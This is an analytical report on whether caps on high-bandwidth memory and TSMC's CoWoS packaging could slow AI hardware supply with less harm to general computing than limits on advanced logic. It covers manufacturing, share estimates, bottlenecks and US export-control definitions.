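# Restricting AI through high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging: would general computing be spared?

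## What high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging are

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Its makers stack several memory dies (pieces of silicon circuitry), and the stack sits right beside a processor instead of elsewhere on the circuit board. CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) is the Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC's method of joining processor dies and HBM stacks in one package. Almost every leading AI accelerator (a data-center chip built mainly to train or run AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU) uses both HBM and CoWoS, while phones, PCs and most ordinary servers use neither.

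That difference matters to anyone who wants to slow AI by limiting hardware. Limiting chip factories, or the lithography machines inside them, would affect phones and laptops as well as AI, while limiting HBM or CoWoS might affect little besides AI. The outcome depends on how companies make these parts, how AI models use memory, and what else could do the same job.

### From wafer to finished accelerator

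Nvidia's Rubin GPU, for example, has two processor dies and, according to Jon Peddie Research, up to 288 GB of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. TSMC makes the processor dies on its N3P process, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. N3P is one of the 3–5 nm processes that count as leading-edge logic (the nanometre figures are more generation names than measurements). Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto a 12-inch silicon wafer, one patch at a time. For the finest layers, they use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch firm ASML makes the EUV machines. The largest patch a machine can print in one step is called a reticle. It measures 26 by 33 mm, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*, and each Rubin die is about that size.

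Dies this big often fail. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that 50–85% of the dies on an advanced wafer work, with lower yields for larger dies. It also estimates that TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's leading-edge capacity. AI companies share that capacity with everyone else who needs a fast, efficient processor. In 2025, Apple alone probably bought more 3 nm-family wafers than the four big accelerator designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) combined.

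The memory comes from a different company's factory. A memory maker first produces DRAM wafers much as it would for a laptop. Then it makes through-silicon vias (TSVs), which are vertical wires running through the die. Silicon Semiconductor's *Making sure that AI and High Bandwidth Memory stack up* describes how one tool etches the holes, another lines them with insulating oxide and a third fills them with copper. Each die is about 30–50 micrometres thick, according to the market researcher TrendForce, and microscopic metal bumps link the dies into a stack. The base die at the bottom holds logic instead of memory and handles the traffic between the stack and the processor. Rubin has eight such stacks of 36 GB each.

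Few of the steps in making HBM are specific to it. Applied Materials' *HBM* gives about 700 process steps for conventional DRAM and around 19 extra materials steps for HBM. This is a toolmaker's count and may leave out some of the assembly and testing, but it suggests that most of the process is shared. The DRAM factory is general-purpose, and the part specific to HBM comes late, when the maker drills, thins and stacks the dies. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States hold 97% of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). *High Bandwidth Memory*, a RAND primer by Freed, Pilz and colleagues (2026), adds that the manufacturing takes place in a handful of East Asian facilities.

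An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data pins, and the wiring needed to connect them to the processor is too fine for a normal circuit board. TSMC therefore places the processor and memory on an interposer, a thin layer, traditionally made of silicon, whose only function is to carry signals between the dies on top of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) likewise states that conventional packaging in general cannot reach the density of connections that modern AI chips need.

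CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which roughly describes how it is made. TSMC bonds the separate chips side by side onto a wafer of interposers. According to WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)*, the company then thins the wafer until the ends of its vias show, adds larger solder bumps to them, and cuts the wafer into units. Each unit goes onto a substrate, the small board that connects the package to the rest of the server. TSMC's product page, *CoWoS®*, describes three variants. CoWoS-S uses a full silicon interposer of up to 3.3 reticles. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper. CoWoS-L embeds small silicon bridges only where the wiring must be densest, which lets the package grow larger. Nvidia adopted CoWoS-L for Blackwell, the generation before Rubin. Anyone drafting a rule about "CoWoS" would have to decide whether it covers all three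 variants.

TSMC now mass-produces packages of 5.5 reticles, roughly the area of a credit card, with room for 12 HBM stacks, and claims yields above 98%. It needs yields that high because each packaging failure also wastes the memory and processor dies already attached.

After a logic wafer leaves the factory, TSMC and its customers spend one to four weeks testing and cutting it, by Epoch AI's estimate, and then about eight more on CoWoS, final assembly and final testing. The HBM has to be on hand before packaging starts, so if deliveries of HBM stopped tomorrow, accelerators would keep arriving for about two months, or longer if the designers had memory in stock. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relays reports that a Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor, Hopper, and that Rubin could take as much as seven times as long.

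TSMC packages chips in dedicated "backend" plants, separate from the factories that print wafers. It has five such plants, all in Taiwan, according to DonanımHaber's *TSMC talebe yetişemiyor*, a Turkish report from July 2026. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* reports that TSMC's Arizona factory can print advanced wafers but not package them, so the company flies them to Taiwan for packaging.

General computing makes some use of these plants. The iPhone's processor went into a different TSMC package, InFO, and 3D InCites (2020) described this as a breakthrough for InFO. But the first customer product in TSMC's chronology of CoWoS is a Xilinx programmable chip from 2012, and later ones include a Fujitsu supercomputer processor and Broadcom networking chips. AMD's new server processor, EPYC Venice, also uses CoWoS, as DonanımHaber notes. AI companies have bought most of the CoWoS supply, though nothing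 about the technique is specific to AI.

### Why processors wait for data

A processor can only calculate on data that has reached it from memory, and for decades processors have sped up faster than memory. William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1994, according to AI Frontiers. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that between 2012 and 2022, the speed of Nvidia's GPUs at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

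Memory bandwidth is how much data a chip can read or write each second. Memory capacity is how much data its memory can hold. Judging a restriction on HBM requires distinguishing the two, which people often confuse. By Ma and Patterson's rough figures, one HBM4 stack holds 48 GB and delivers 1,638 GB per second, while one module of DDR5, the DRAM in ordinary servers and PCs, holds 64 GB and delivers 51 GB per second. The cheap DDR5 module therefore holds more data, but the HBM4 stack is 32 times as fast and moves about ten times as much data per watt.

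Whether the speed is worth paying for depends on the work. Engineers use a simple bound called the roofline model, which Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, apply to AI chips:

achievable speed ≤ min(P, B × I)

Here P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the job's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte fetched. If I is smaller than P/B, memory bandwidth limits the job's speed and some of the arithmetic units sit idle. Rubin's advertised peak is 50 petaflops (50 million billion operations a second, with four-bit numbers and a favourable pattern of zeros) and its bandwidth is up to 22 TB per second, so the threshold is roughly 2,300 operations per byte.

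Running a language model has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the chip processes all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the prompt together. It uses each model weight it fetches for every token, so arithmetic is usually the limit. In decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time. For each new token it has to fetch the weights again and reread the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation, so memory bandwidth is usually the limit. *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory systems for AI, reports that the Qwen3 model needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation in decode as in prefill.

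Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 GB at 16 bits each. During decode for a single user, the chip does about two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition. That is one operation per byte, or four if the weights are stored at four bits each. Both figures are far below the threshold, so bandwidth alone determines the speed. At 22 TB per second, one pass through the weights takes 6.4 milliseconds, which allows at most about 156 tokens per second. Three DDR5 modules could hold the same model, but reading the weights from all three in parallel would take about 0.9 seconds per token.

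By Patel and Singh's figures, the cache for one 128,000-token conversation with this model takes another 43 GB. A Rubin could hold the weights and at most three such conversations. Memory capacity determines how many chips an operator needs to run a model and how many users can share them, while bandwidth determines how fast the model answers.

The division between the phases has exceptions. Operators group many users' requests into a batch, so that one reading of the weights serves them all. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, shows that decode becomes more limited by arithmetic as batches grow, and that prefill becomes more limited by memory when prompts are very short or very long. But even with batching, each conversation has its own cache, so the part of decode that reads the caches stays limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size, as Patel and Singh point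 out.

Training resembles prefill in that the chip processes whole sequences in parallel and is often limited by arithmetic. It still needs a lot of memory capacity, because it must hold the weights plus gradients and running statistics for each weight. A shortage of HBM would therefore probably hurt decode first and training less directly. The effect on decode matters because "reasoning" models use decode to write long chains of intermediate text before they answer.

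### Restricting an input instead of a chip

An input restriction is a cap, licence requirement, monitoring duty or ban on something that goes into accelerators, rather than on the accelerators themselves. HBM suits this kind of restriction because memory makers produce it separately and sell it as a distinct product before somebody else attaches it.

The forms of restriction differ in what they can achieve. A production cap limits how many stacks or packages makers may produce in a year. A licence requirement makes sales conditional on an authority's approval. A monitoring duty obliges makers to report what they produce and who takes it. This limits nothing by itself, but without it regulators would have to guess whether makers were keeping to a cap. A government can also bar sales to some buyers but not others, as the United States did in December 2024 when it restricted sales of HBM to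 China. Only this last form has much of a track record for HBM, and it is an awkward precedent for slowing AI as a whole, because the makers went on selling all they could produce. Epoch AI finds that the American rules redirected a meaningful share of the memory toward American designers.

The claim under test is that a real limit on HBM or CoWoS would slow AI while doing less harm to phones, PCs and ordinary servers than a limit on lithography machines or chip factories. For this to be true, the input must be exclusive, necessary and controllable. It must be used almost only for AI, or limiting it would also harm other products. AI must be unable to do well without it, or designers would switch to another memory, another package or a more efficient algorithm, and the limit would achieve little. And somebody must be able to monitor and restrict its production. Control looks promising because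 only three companies make the memory and one, TSMC, dominates the packaging. But TSMC is already spreading the work. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, has agreed to make interposers for CoWoS in the United States, with output due to ramp up in 2028.

AI accelerators need lithography and factory capacity, and few firms supply either, which makes them easier to control. But neither is used only for AI. The factories that make accelerator wafers also make phone and PC processors, and memory makers buy ASML's EUV machines for their own lines. Epoch AI estimates that the four big accelerator designers took over 90% of HBM and CoWoS supply in 2025 but only about 12% of advanced logic. If a government cut advanced logic output and every customer lost the same proportion, about 88 of every 100 wafers lost would have gone to something other than those designers' accelerators.

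The real split would probably be worse for general computing. Epoch AI observes that accelerator designers could expand their share of logic wafers by outbidding other customers. If they outbid everyone, total output would have to fall by almost nine-tenths before they ran short, and by then hardly any new phones would be made. However, Epoch AI expects AI's 12% share of advanced capacity to grow as chips like Rubin move to 3 nm, which would make a limit on factories slightly better targeted at AI.

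## Measuring how far each input is used only for AI

Much of the case for restricting these inputs rests on Epoch AI's estimate that four designers took over 90% of HBM and CoWoS in 2025, but only about 12% of 3–5 nm logic. No company publishes these shares. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, memory makers report HBM revenue only occasionally, and Nvidia reports revenue by business segment instead of by chip. Epoch AI therefore had to estimate both the amount the four designers took and the total supply of each input.

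### How Epoch AI builds its estimates

The calculation has this form:

share = (chips produced × amount of the input per chip ÷ yield) ÷ total supply of the input

To count chips, Epoch AI divides each company's revenue by estimated selling prices, then adds chips that Nvidia and AMD had built but not sold. These include 600,000–700,000 H20s, which Nvidia made for China and which American export rules left unsold in April 2025. They also include about 700,000 H200s that Nvidia, according to Reuters, still held at the end of that year. Epoch AI counts each chip's HBM and packaging as used about eight weeks before the chip was sold.

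The amount of HBM per chip is public. For example, Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB and its B300 has 288 GB. For packaging, Epoch AI estimates the size of each interposer, calculates how many fit on a 12-inch wafer, and then allows for units that fail.

Total supply is harder to estimate, and Epoch AI uses a different method for each input. For HBM, it starts from Micron's public statement that the market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, so the HBM share is a share of value. For CoWoS, it takes analysts' reports of monthly capacity at the end of each year and interpolates linearly between them. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from 3 nm and 5 nm wafers by an estimated price (about $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer) and scales up the result to include TSMC's competitors.

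Most of these numbers are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each one a range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation picks a random value from each range, calculates the shares, and repeats this 10,000 times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results is the interval around it. The interval shows how much errors in prices or yields could change the estimate, but it doesn't account for wrong assumptions in the model, such as assuming that capacity grew in a straight line if it actually grew in jumps.

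Outside estimates are close to Epoch AI's. Epoch AI reports that TrendForce's figures for the four designers add up to 95% of HBM by value in 2025, compared with about 90% in its own model, and that JP Morgan estimated AMD's CoWoS use at 52,000 wafers, compared with its own estimate of 55,000. Epoch AI also cites customer shares from SemiWiki, a semiconductor website, as a check, but this is weaker evidence because its CoWoS capacity figures came partly from the same site.

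Epoch AI has put the designers' share of CoWoS at over 90%, 87% and 80–85%, and these figures are compatible because they cover different periods. The first estimate compared the designers' use with supply from roughly November 2024 to November 2025, which came to 580,000–625,000 wafers. The later model gives 87% for calendar 2025, when TSMC had more capacity (the model's figures imply about 640,000 wafers). Within that year the share fell from 99% in the first quarter to 83%, 86% and 84% in the next three, because TSMC was adding capacity quickly. The "roughly 80–85%" in Epoch AI's introduction to the explorer describes the share after the first quarter. Someone designing a rule now should start from that 80–85% figure.

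The logic share fell for a similar reason. The first estimate used a window that began in September 2024 and included 3.2–3.5 million wafers, while the later model's quarterly figures for 2025 add up to 3.8 million. The larger total alone would lower the share from 12% to 10–11%, and the later model's estimate is about 10%.

The four designers' share of HBM rose instead, from about 66% in 2024 to about 90% in 2025 and 97% in the last quarter. A good part of this rise was probably American AI companies replacing Chinese ones, rather than AI pushing out other kinds of computing. In the last quarter of 2024, 36% of HBM went to buyers other than the four designers. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped around 7 million stacks to Chinese companies in December alone, just before American export controls took effect. Epoch AI calculates that those stacks were worth $1.3–1.7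 billion, at least half of the unexplained $2.65 billion. Chinese AI accelerators such as Huawei's Ascend 910B also use this memory.

The four companies' share of an input differs from AI's share because Epoch AI does not track Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Huawei or several smaller designers. Their use is included in a row labelled "Other", along with idle capacity, parts in suppliers' warehouses and modelling error.

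Epoch AI's data end with 2025. The nearest equivalent for 2026 is in *AI Supply Chain*, a Morgan Stanley note from May, in which Chan, Yen and colleagues (2026) expect customers to take 1.48 million wafers of CoWoS and similar packaging from TSMC's competitors that year. The accelerators they list by name account for 1.17 million of these, or 79%. The rest includes 90,000 wafers for Vera, the CPU that sits beside Nvidia's accelerators, 50,000 for AMD's Venice server CPU, and others for custom chips they don't identify. Some of those custom chips are surely for AI, so 79% is probably a minimum.

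For HBM, the same note puts demand from AI chips at 32.3 billion gigabits in 2026. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), equates 27.7 billion gigabits with nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, which implies a total of about 35 billion and an AI share of about 93%. The two firms use different models, so the second digit of that share is not reliable. The share is still close to Epoch AI's figure, even though it is measured in bits instead of dollars.

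### What a cut would take from other users

When a cut costs every buyer the same proportion, AI bears a fraction s of the loss, where s is its share of the input, and everyone else bears 1 − s. Each unit taken from AI therefore takes

(1 − s) ÷ s

units from other users. At a share of 90% this is about 0.11, so removing 100 stacks of HBM from AI would remove 11 from everyone else. At 80% it is 0.25. At 12%, the figure for logic, it is 7.3. By this measure a cut in logic does about 66 times as much collateral damage as a cut in HBM, and about 29 times as much as a cut in CoWoS at the lower share.

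These ratios count units of the input, but a unit may matter more to one buyer than to another. Supercomputer and router makers, who are among the few buyers of HBM outside AI, may have no substitute for it, while a phone maker short of 3 nm wafers can keep last year's processor in production.

The larger problem is the assumption that everyone loses the same proportion. A cap on output doesn't determine who goes without, and if the makers sell to the highest bidder, AI companies will usually win. Suppose AI buys 90 of every 100 units of HBM and the supply is halved. If AI companies outbid everyone, they lose 40 units and other users lose all 10 of theirs. Other users then lose 0.25 units for each unit AI loses, instead of the 0.11 they would lose under proportional cuts. A cap that removed only 10 units might take none from AI and leave other users with no HBM. A mild cap could therefore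 harm other users without restricting AI, unless it reserved some supply for buyers outside AI.

Licensing by end use would change the result the other way. If the authority approved every sale for phones, PCs and ordinary servers and limited only the rest, non-AI users would lose almost nothing, whichever input it chose. This could work even for logic, since TSMC knows whose design it is manufacturing. The advantage of an exclusive input would then be administrative. About 10 in 100 units of HBM would need clearance as something other than AI, compared with 88 in 100 for advanced logic, and each clearance could involve a false declaration or a mistake.

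Measuring HBM by value introduces a smaller error, because buyers outside AI may well use older, cheaper generations. If they held 10% of the market by value but paid a third less per gigabyte than AI buyers, they would hold 14% of the gigabytes, and the ratio would rise from 0.11 to 0.17.

Epoch AI also assigns chips to AI by who designed them, not by how buyers use them. Some Nvidia and AMD accelerators go to high-performance computing (HPC), meaning scientific and engineering simulation on supercomputers. If HPC took 5% of them, AI's share of HBM would drop from 90% to about 86%, and the ratio would again be about 0.17. Counting AI chips from the designers that Epoch AI leaves out would lower the ratio. If half of the 13% of CoWoS outside the four designers in 2025 went to other AI chips, the CoWoS ratio would fall from 0.15 to 0.07.

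None of these corrections comes close to closing the gap with logic at 7.3, and they all matter less than who gets the remaining supply.

### Whether the exclusivity will last

The first product to use HBM was a PC gaming card, AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X. eWeek's *AMD Launches Radeon GPUs With High Bandwidth Memory* reported that it would go on sale on 24 June 2015. *AMD's Next Generation GPU and High Bandwidth Memory Architecture* (Macri, 2015), a set of slides by one of AMD's technology chiefs, describes a card with 4 GB of HBM and a bandwidth of 512 GB per second, up from 320 GB per second on its predecessor. AMD had developed the memory with SK Hynix for graphics rather than AI, because GDDR5, the graphics memory of the time, was using too much power. The card also had what AMD called the first high-volume interposer. Demand from PC gamers therefore helped bring both HBM and the packaging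 around it into mass production.

Gaming cards now use GDDR, the memory that HBM was meant to replace. Their makers may have lost interest in HBM, or they may have been unable to afford it. Market share can't distinguish the two, because the makers buy no HBM in either case. If many buyers have been priced out, the ratio leaves out some of the harm, since it counts only losses to current buyers. A cap would keep prices high and keep those who were priced out from returning for longer.

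There is direct evidence that AI demand leaves other users short of packaging. DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (November 2026), a Taiwanese trade-press article, reports that TSMC's CoWoS lines are full and that its accelerator customers have priority. Server CPU makers can't get enough CoWoS capacity there, so their orders have moved to ASE, SPIL and Amkor, which specialise in packaging and testing and offer similar methods.

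Their demand is also growing fast. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* reports estimates that Venice's demand will rise from 50,000 wafers in 2026 to 270,000 in 2027, which would be a tenth of all CoWoS demand. DIGITIMES expects Venice and Vera to push demand for CoWoS-like packaging at ASE and Amkor to 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times the 2026 figure, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. Demand from TSMC's own CoWoS customers would be 2.165 million wafers.

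Whether a server CPU counts as "general computing" depends partly on how the term is defined. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley links AMD's growing share of CoWoS to agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks over many steps and need ordinary processors to do it). AMD describes its server processors as serving cloud, enterprise, HPC and AI customers. A bank's payroll system may run on the same model of CPU as a coding agent, and nobody in the packaging plant could tell which use a given CPU was for. TSMC's own lines may stay mostly AI because TSMC puts accelerators first, but a restriction that also covered ASE and Amkor would affect a growing number of ordinary servers.

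Meanwhile, a growing share of logic production is going to AI. Phones used to account for most demand for TSMC's 3 nm process, but AI companies are moving in, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026). Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Their count includes accelerators and the CPUs and networking chips that go into AI systems. If we count CoWoS the same way, adding Vera and 60,000 wafers that Chan and colleagues list for Nvidia's Spectrum and CPX chips, AI's share of CoWoS in 2026 rises from 79% to about 90%.

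If AI's share is 86%, a cut in 3 nm wafers would take only 0.16 units from other users for each unit taken from AI, about the same as a cut in CoWoS in 2025. On these figures, restricting packaging could have almost no advantage over restricting 3 nm production next year. But AI's share is high partly because phone makers are moving to 2 nm. A limit on factories or lithography machines would still affect them at 2 nm, and would also cover the 5 nm family, which is still in heavy use.

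The share of all 3–5 nm logic in 2026 is therefore the better comparison with Epoch AI's 12%. The accelerators listed by Chan and colleagues would need just over a million wafers from these processes in 2026. Epoch AI's figures for the last quarter of 2025 imply that the world produces about 4.3 million such wafers a year. As a rough estimate, AI accelerators would take about a quarter of that output if it stayed level, or somewhat less if it grew. At a quarter, the ratio would be about 3, down from 7.3 but still more than ten times the ratio for HBM or CoWoS.

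| Input | Year | AI's share | Units lost to others per unit taken from AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, by value | 2025 | about 90% | 0.11 | Epoch AI |
| HBM, by bits | 2026 | about 93% | 0.08 | Chan and colleagues; Chiam and colleagues |
| CoWoS | after March 2025 | 80–85% | 0.18–0.25 | Epoch AI |
| CoWoS and similar | 2026 | at least 79% | at most 0.26 | Chan and colleagues |
| 3–5 nm logic | 2025 | 10–12% | 7.3–9 | Epoch AI |
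| 3–5 nm logic | 2026 | about 25% | 3 | Chan and colleagues; Epoch AI |
| 3 nm logic only | 2026 | just under 60% | 0.7 | Chiam and colleagues |
| 3 nm logic only | 2027 | 86% | 0.16 | Chiam and colleagues |

Of the three inputs, HBM seems the most likely to remain used mainly for AI. AI's share of HBM use has stayed high by every count, and no non-AI product seems to be taking a growing share of HBM the way server CPUs are taking a growing share of CoWoS. This applies only to finished HBM stacks, not to the DRAM wafers used to make them.

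### From a cap on parts to lost computing

Knowing who would lose the parts doesn't tell us how much AI computing would disappear. The number of accelerators that companies can build is at most

N = min(H/h, C/c, L/l)

where H, C and L are the supplies of HBM, CoWoS wafers and logic wafers available for AI, and h, c and l are the amounts that one chip takes. Only the smallest of the three terms matters. A cap on an input that is not the scarcest does nothing until it has used up the slack.

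The scarcest input has changed about once a year. Epoch AI's data point to CoWoS in late 2024 and early 2025, and to HBM in the second half of 2025. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues considered 3 nm wafers the main bottleneck and reported that CoWoS was easing, because TSMC saw no point in building packaging lines for wafers it couldn't produce. By September, 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS were all short, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). A cap therefore has to follow measured use, because a CoWoS cap set in March at 95% of capacity might have slowed nothing, while the same cap six months later might have left AI companies with fewer chips.

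A limit on HBM might also leave phones with more advanced logic than they would otherwise get. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the phone industry's 3 nm wafers to AI would yield about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. At 288 GB each, those GPUs would need about 200 million GB of HBM, around 5% of the year's demand. If a cap made that memory unavailable, AI companies would have less reason to outbid phone makers for the wafers.

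This works only if less HBM means fewer chips, but designers can instead put less memory on each chip. They have a strong motive to do so, because halving the memory on a typical chip would save nearly a third of its component cost. Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips in late 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024, while packaging made up 15% and logic dies 13%. Even if all its cost estimates were off in the direction that most lowers HBM's share, HBM would still make up more than half.

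They could also reduce the memory on each chip. Nvidia's H100 carried 80 GB, its H200 141 GB and its B300 288 GB, so a B300 with half its memory would have about as much as an H200. Amazon's Trainium 3 has 144 GB, in four stacks of 36 GB, according to Chan and colleagues.

The note lists about 16 million accelerators for 2026, with an average of about 240 GB of HBM each. By a rough calculation, half that HBM would still equip nearly 14 million chips with 144 GB each, so a 50% cut in memory would reduce the number of chips by about 15%. At 80 GB each, the halved supply would be more than enough for all 16 million, and some other input would limit production.

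But the smaller chips would be worth less, by an amount that depends on the work. A Rubin with 144 GB could still hold the 16-bit weights of Llama 3 70B, but it would have no room for a 128,000-token conversation, while a full-size Rubin has room for three. An operator would have to spread the model over two of the smaller chips, which together could serve those three conversations. The number of long conversations that the world's accelerators can hold at once would therefore fall by about half, in line with total memory, even though most of the arithmetic capacity remained.

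Speed depends on how designers reduce the memory. If they mount four stacks instead of eight, bandwidth halves, and the earlier single-user limit of 156 tokens per second falls to 78. If they keep eight stacks but put fewer dies in each, they can preserve most of the bandwidth. A cap on stacks encourages designers to use fewer stacks, while a cap on gigabytes encourages them to use fewer dies per stack.

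So halving HBM would remove roughly half of AI's capacity for long conversations but perhaps only 15% of its arithmetic capacity, or none. Training would probably suffer less than serving models to users, partly because it can spread its memory needs over many linked chips. The cut may therefore do less than some hope to slow the development of new models. A cap on HBM would also leave some AI hardware unaffected, because mid-range AI chips mostly use graphics DRAM (TrendForce, 2025).

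CoWoS offers less room for this kind of saving, because every accelerator with HBM takes up some packaging area. But the area per chip varies. Chan and colleagues put the yield of one wafer at 27 H200s, 14 B300s or 8 Rubins. A B300 and a Rubin each have two processor dies of about the same size, so a wafer of B300s carries 28 large dies and a wafer of Rubins only 16. If wafers were tightly capped, Nvidia might keep making the older, more compact B300 for longer. This would offset only part of the loss from the cap, because Rubin's dies are faster.

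Existing inventory would delay the effect a little. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch AI's middle assumptions imply that about $1.4 billion of this was HBM for Nvidia's accelerators. At Nvidia's rate of use in late 2025, that HBM would last about two weeks, on top of the roughly two months' worth of chips already in packaging and testing.

### The chips already in use

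A cap on new parts leaves every installed accelerator running. This matters less the faster the stock grows, and at present most of the stock is new. Chan and colleagues count 1.18 million CoWoS wafers for 2023 through 2025 and expect 1.48 million for 2026.

Digital Citizen reports estimates that demand for CoWoS wafers will reach 2.7 million in 2027. If supply met that demand, the total produced since 2023 would roughly double during the year, from 2.66 million to 5.36 million. If a government halved the 2027 supply, the total would reach about 4 million, which is 25% less than without the cap but still 50% more than a year earlier. Even if CoWoS production stopped completely, the total would stay at 2.66 million. These totals include some CPUs and ignore retired chips. They also count wafers from 2023 and 2027 equally, although newer chips are faster, so the cap would reduce computing by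 a somewhat larger percentage than it reduced the wafer total.

HBM use is growing so fast that even freezing output would leave companies with much less than they expect. TrendForce forecast in October 2025 that HBM consumption would grow by more than 70% in 2026. Holding output at the 2025 level would therefore have removed at least 41% of the expected 2026 supply, without any factory cutting production.

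Operators would also keep old chips longer. Chiam and colleagues report that rental prices for Hopper GPUs were still rising in early 2026, although the chips were almost two generations old. A cap would make them more valuable still. A company that wanted to train a large model could also move accelerators from serving customers to training. A limit on HBM or CoWoS would therefore do little to stop a training run that fits on machines its developer already has.

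## Defining what is restricted and where to enforce it

A government that wants to limit AI hardware could regulate the finished accelerator, the HBM stack, the packaging step or the tools that make the parts. American export rules already define all four. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes these rules, wanted to keep AI hardware from China and never capped production. But a production cap would need the same definitions, and several years of use have exposed some of their weaknesses.

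### The finished chip

BIS identifies accelerators by how fast they calculate. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations, with a multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) puts a chip in the most restricted category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP per square millimetre of die) is at least 5.92. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A laptop chip that does 50 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 400.

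Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt if their total processing performance is below 4,800. This exemption covers phones and nearly all PCs. The main exceptions are the fastest gaming cards, which need a license or a license exception, and supercomputers, which often use the same accelerators as AI companies.

A rule on finished chips can also limit memory bandwidth directly. In January 2026, BIS (2026) began reviewing exports to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second, such as Nvidia's H200. Rubin's 22 TB per second is more than three times that bandwidth limit.

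Even a definition that covers few products can be difficult to enforce, because it can require supervision of many companies. The accelerators made in 2026 will go to data centers around the world, and their owners can resell them or rent them out. In November 2026, BIS tried to deal with renting through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a licence to supply chips to any data center, wherever it is, that provides a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers.

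### The memory stack

The American rule on HBM dates from December 2024, when BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added an entry numbered 3A090.c to the export control list. It covers DRAM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 GB per second per square millimetre:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth ÷ area of the stack or package

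BIS used density because a limit on bandwidth alone would be easy to avoid. If the limit were 1,000 GB per second per stack, a designer could replace one stack of 1,200 GB per second with two of 600. Each smaller stack would have half the bandwidth but about the same density. The entry also applies whether or not the memory follows the standards of JEDEC, the industry body that specifies HBM, so a maker can't avoid it with a slightly different design.

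To see what the line covers, take an HBM3E stack, the generation before HBM4. It has 1,024 data pins, and at 9.6 gigabits per second each they deliver 1,229 GB per second. The stack measures roughly 110 mm², which gives a density of about 11. The same calculation for other memory gives these results:

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB per second) | Approximate area (mm²) | Density | Area at which density would be exactly 2 (mm²) |
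|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2, 2.0 gigabits per pin | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | 128 |
| HBM2E, 3.6 gigabits per pin | 461 | 110 | 4.2 | 230 |
| HBM3E, 9.6 gigabits per pin | 1,229 | 110 | 11 | 614 |
| GDDR7 chip, 32 pins at 32 gigabits | 128 | 168 | 0.8 | 64 |
| LPDDR5X package, 64 pins at 9.6 gigabits | 77 | 174 | 0.4 | 38 |

The areas are rounded and vary between makers, but the last column shows that this hardly affects which side of the line current memory falls on. An HBM3E stack would have to be more than five times as large to fall below the line, and a GDDR7 chip would have to shrink by more than half to rise above it. The line therefore separates HBM from the memory in gaming cards, phones and laptops, as BIS intended. It could continue to do so for some time, because a GDDR7 chip in the same package would need about 336 GB per second to reach the line, or 2.6 times its present bandwidth.

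The weak spot is that BIS uses the area of the package when a stack sits inside one. Someone could mount one HBM3E stack in an otherwise empty package 25 mm square, bringing the density just below 2. The buyer would then have to remove the stack undamaged, which may not be practical. A cap could avoid the problem by counting stacks when the memory maker finishes them, before anyone packages them.

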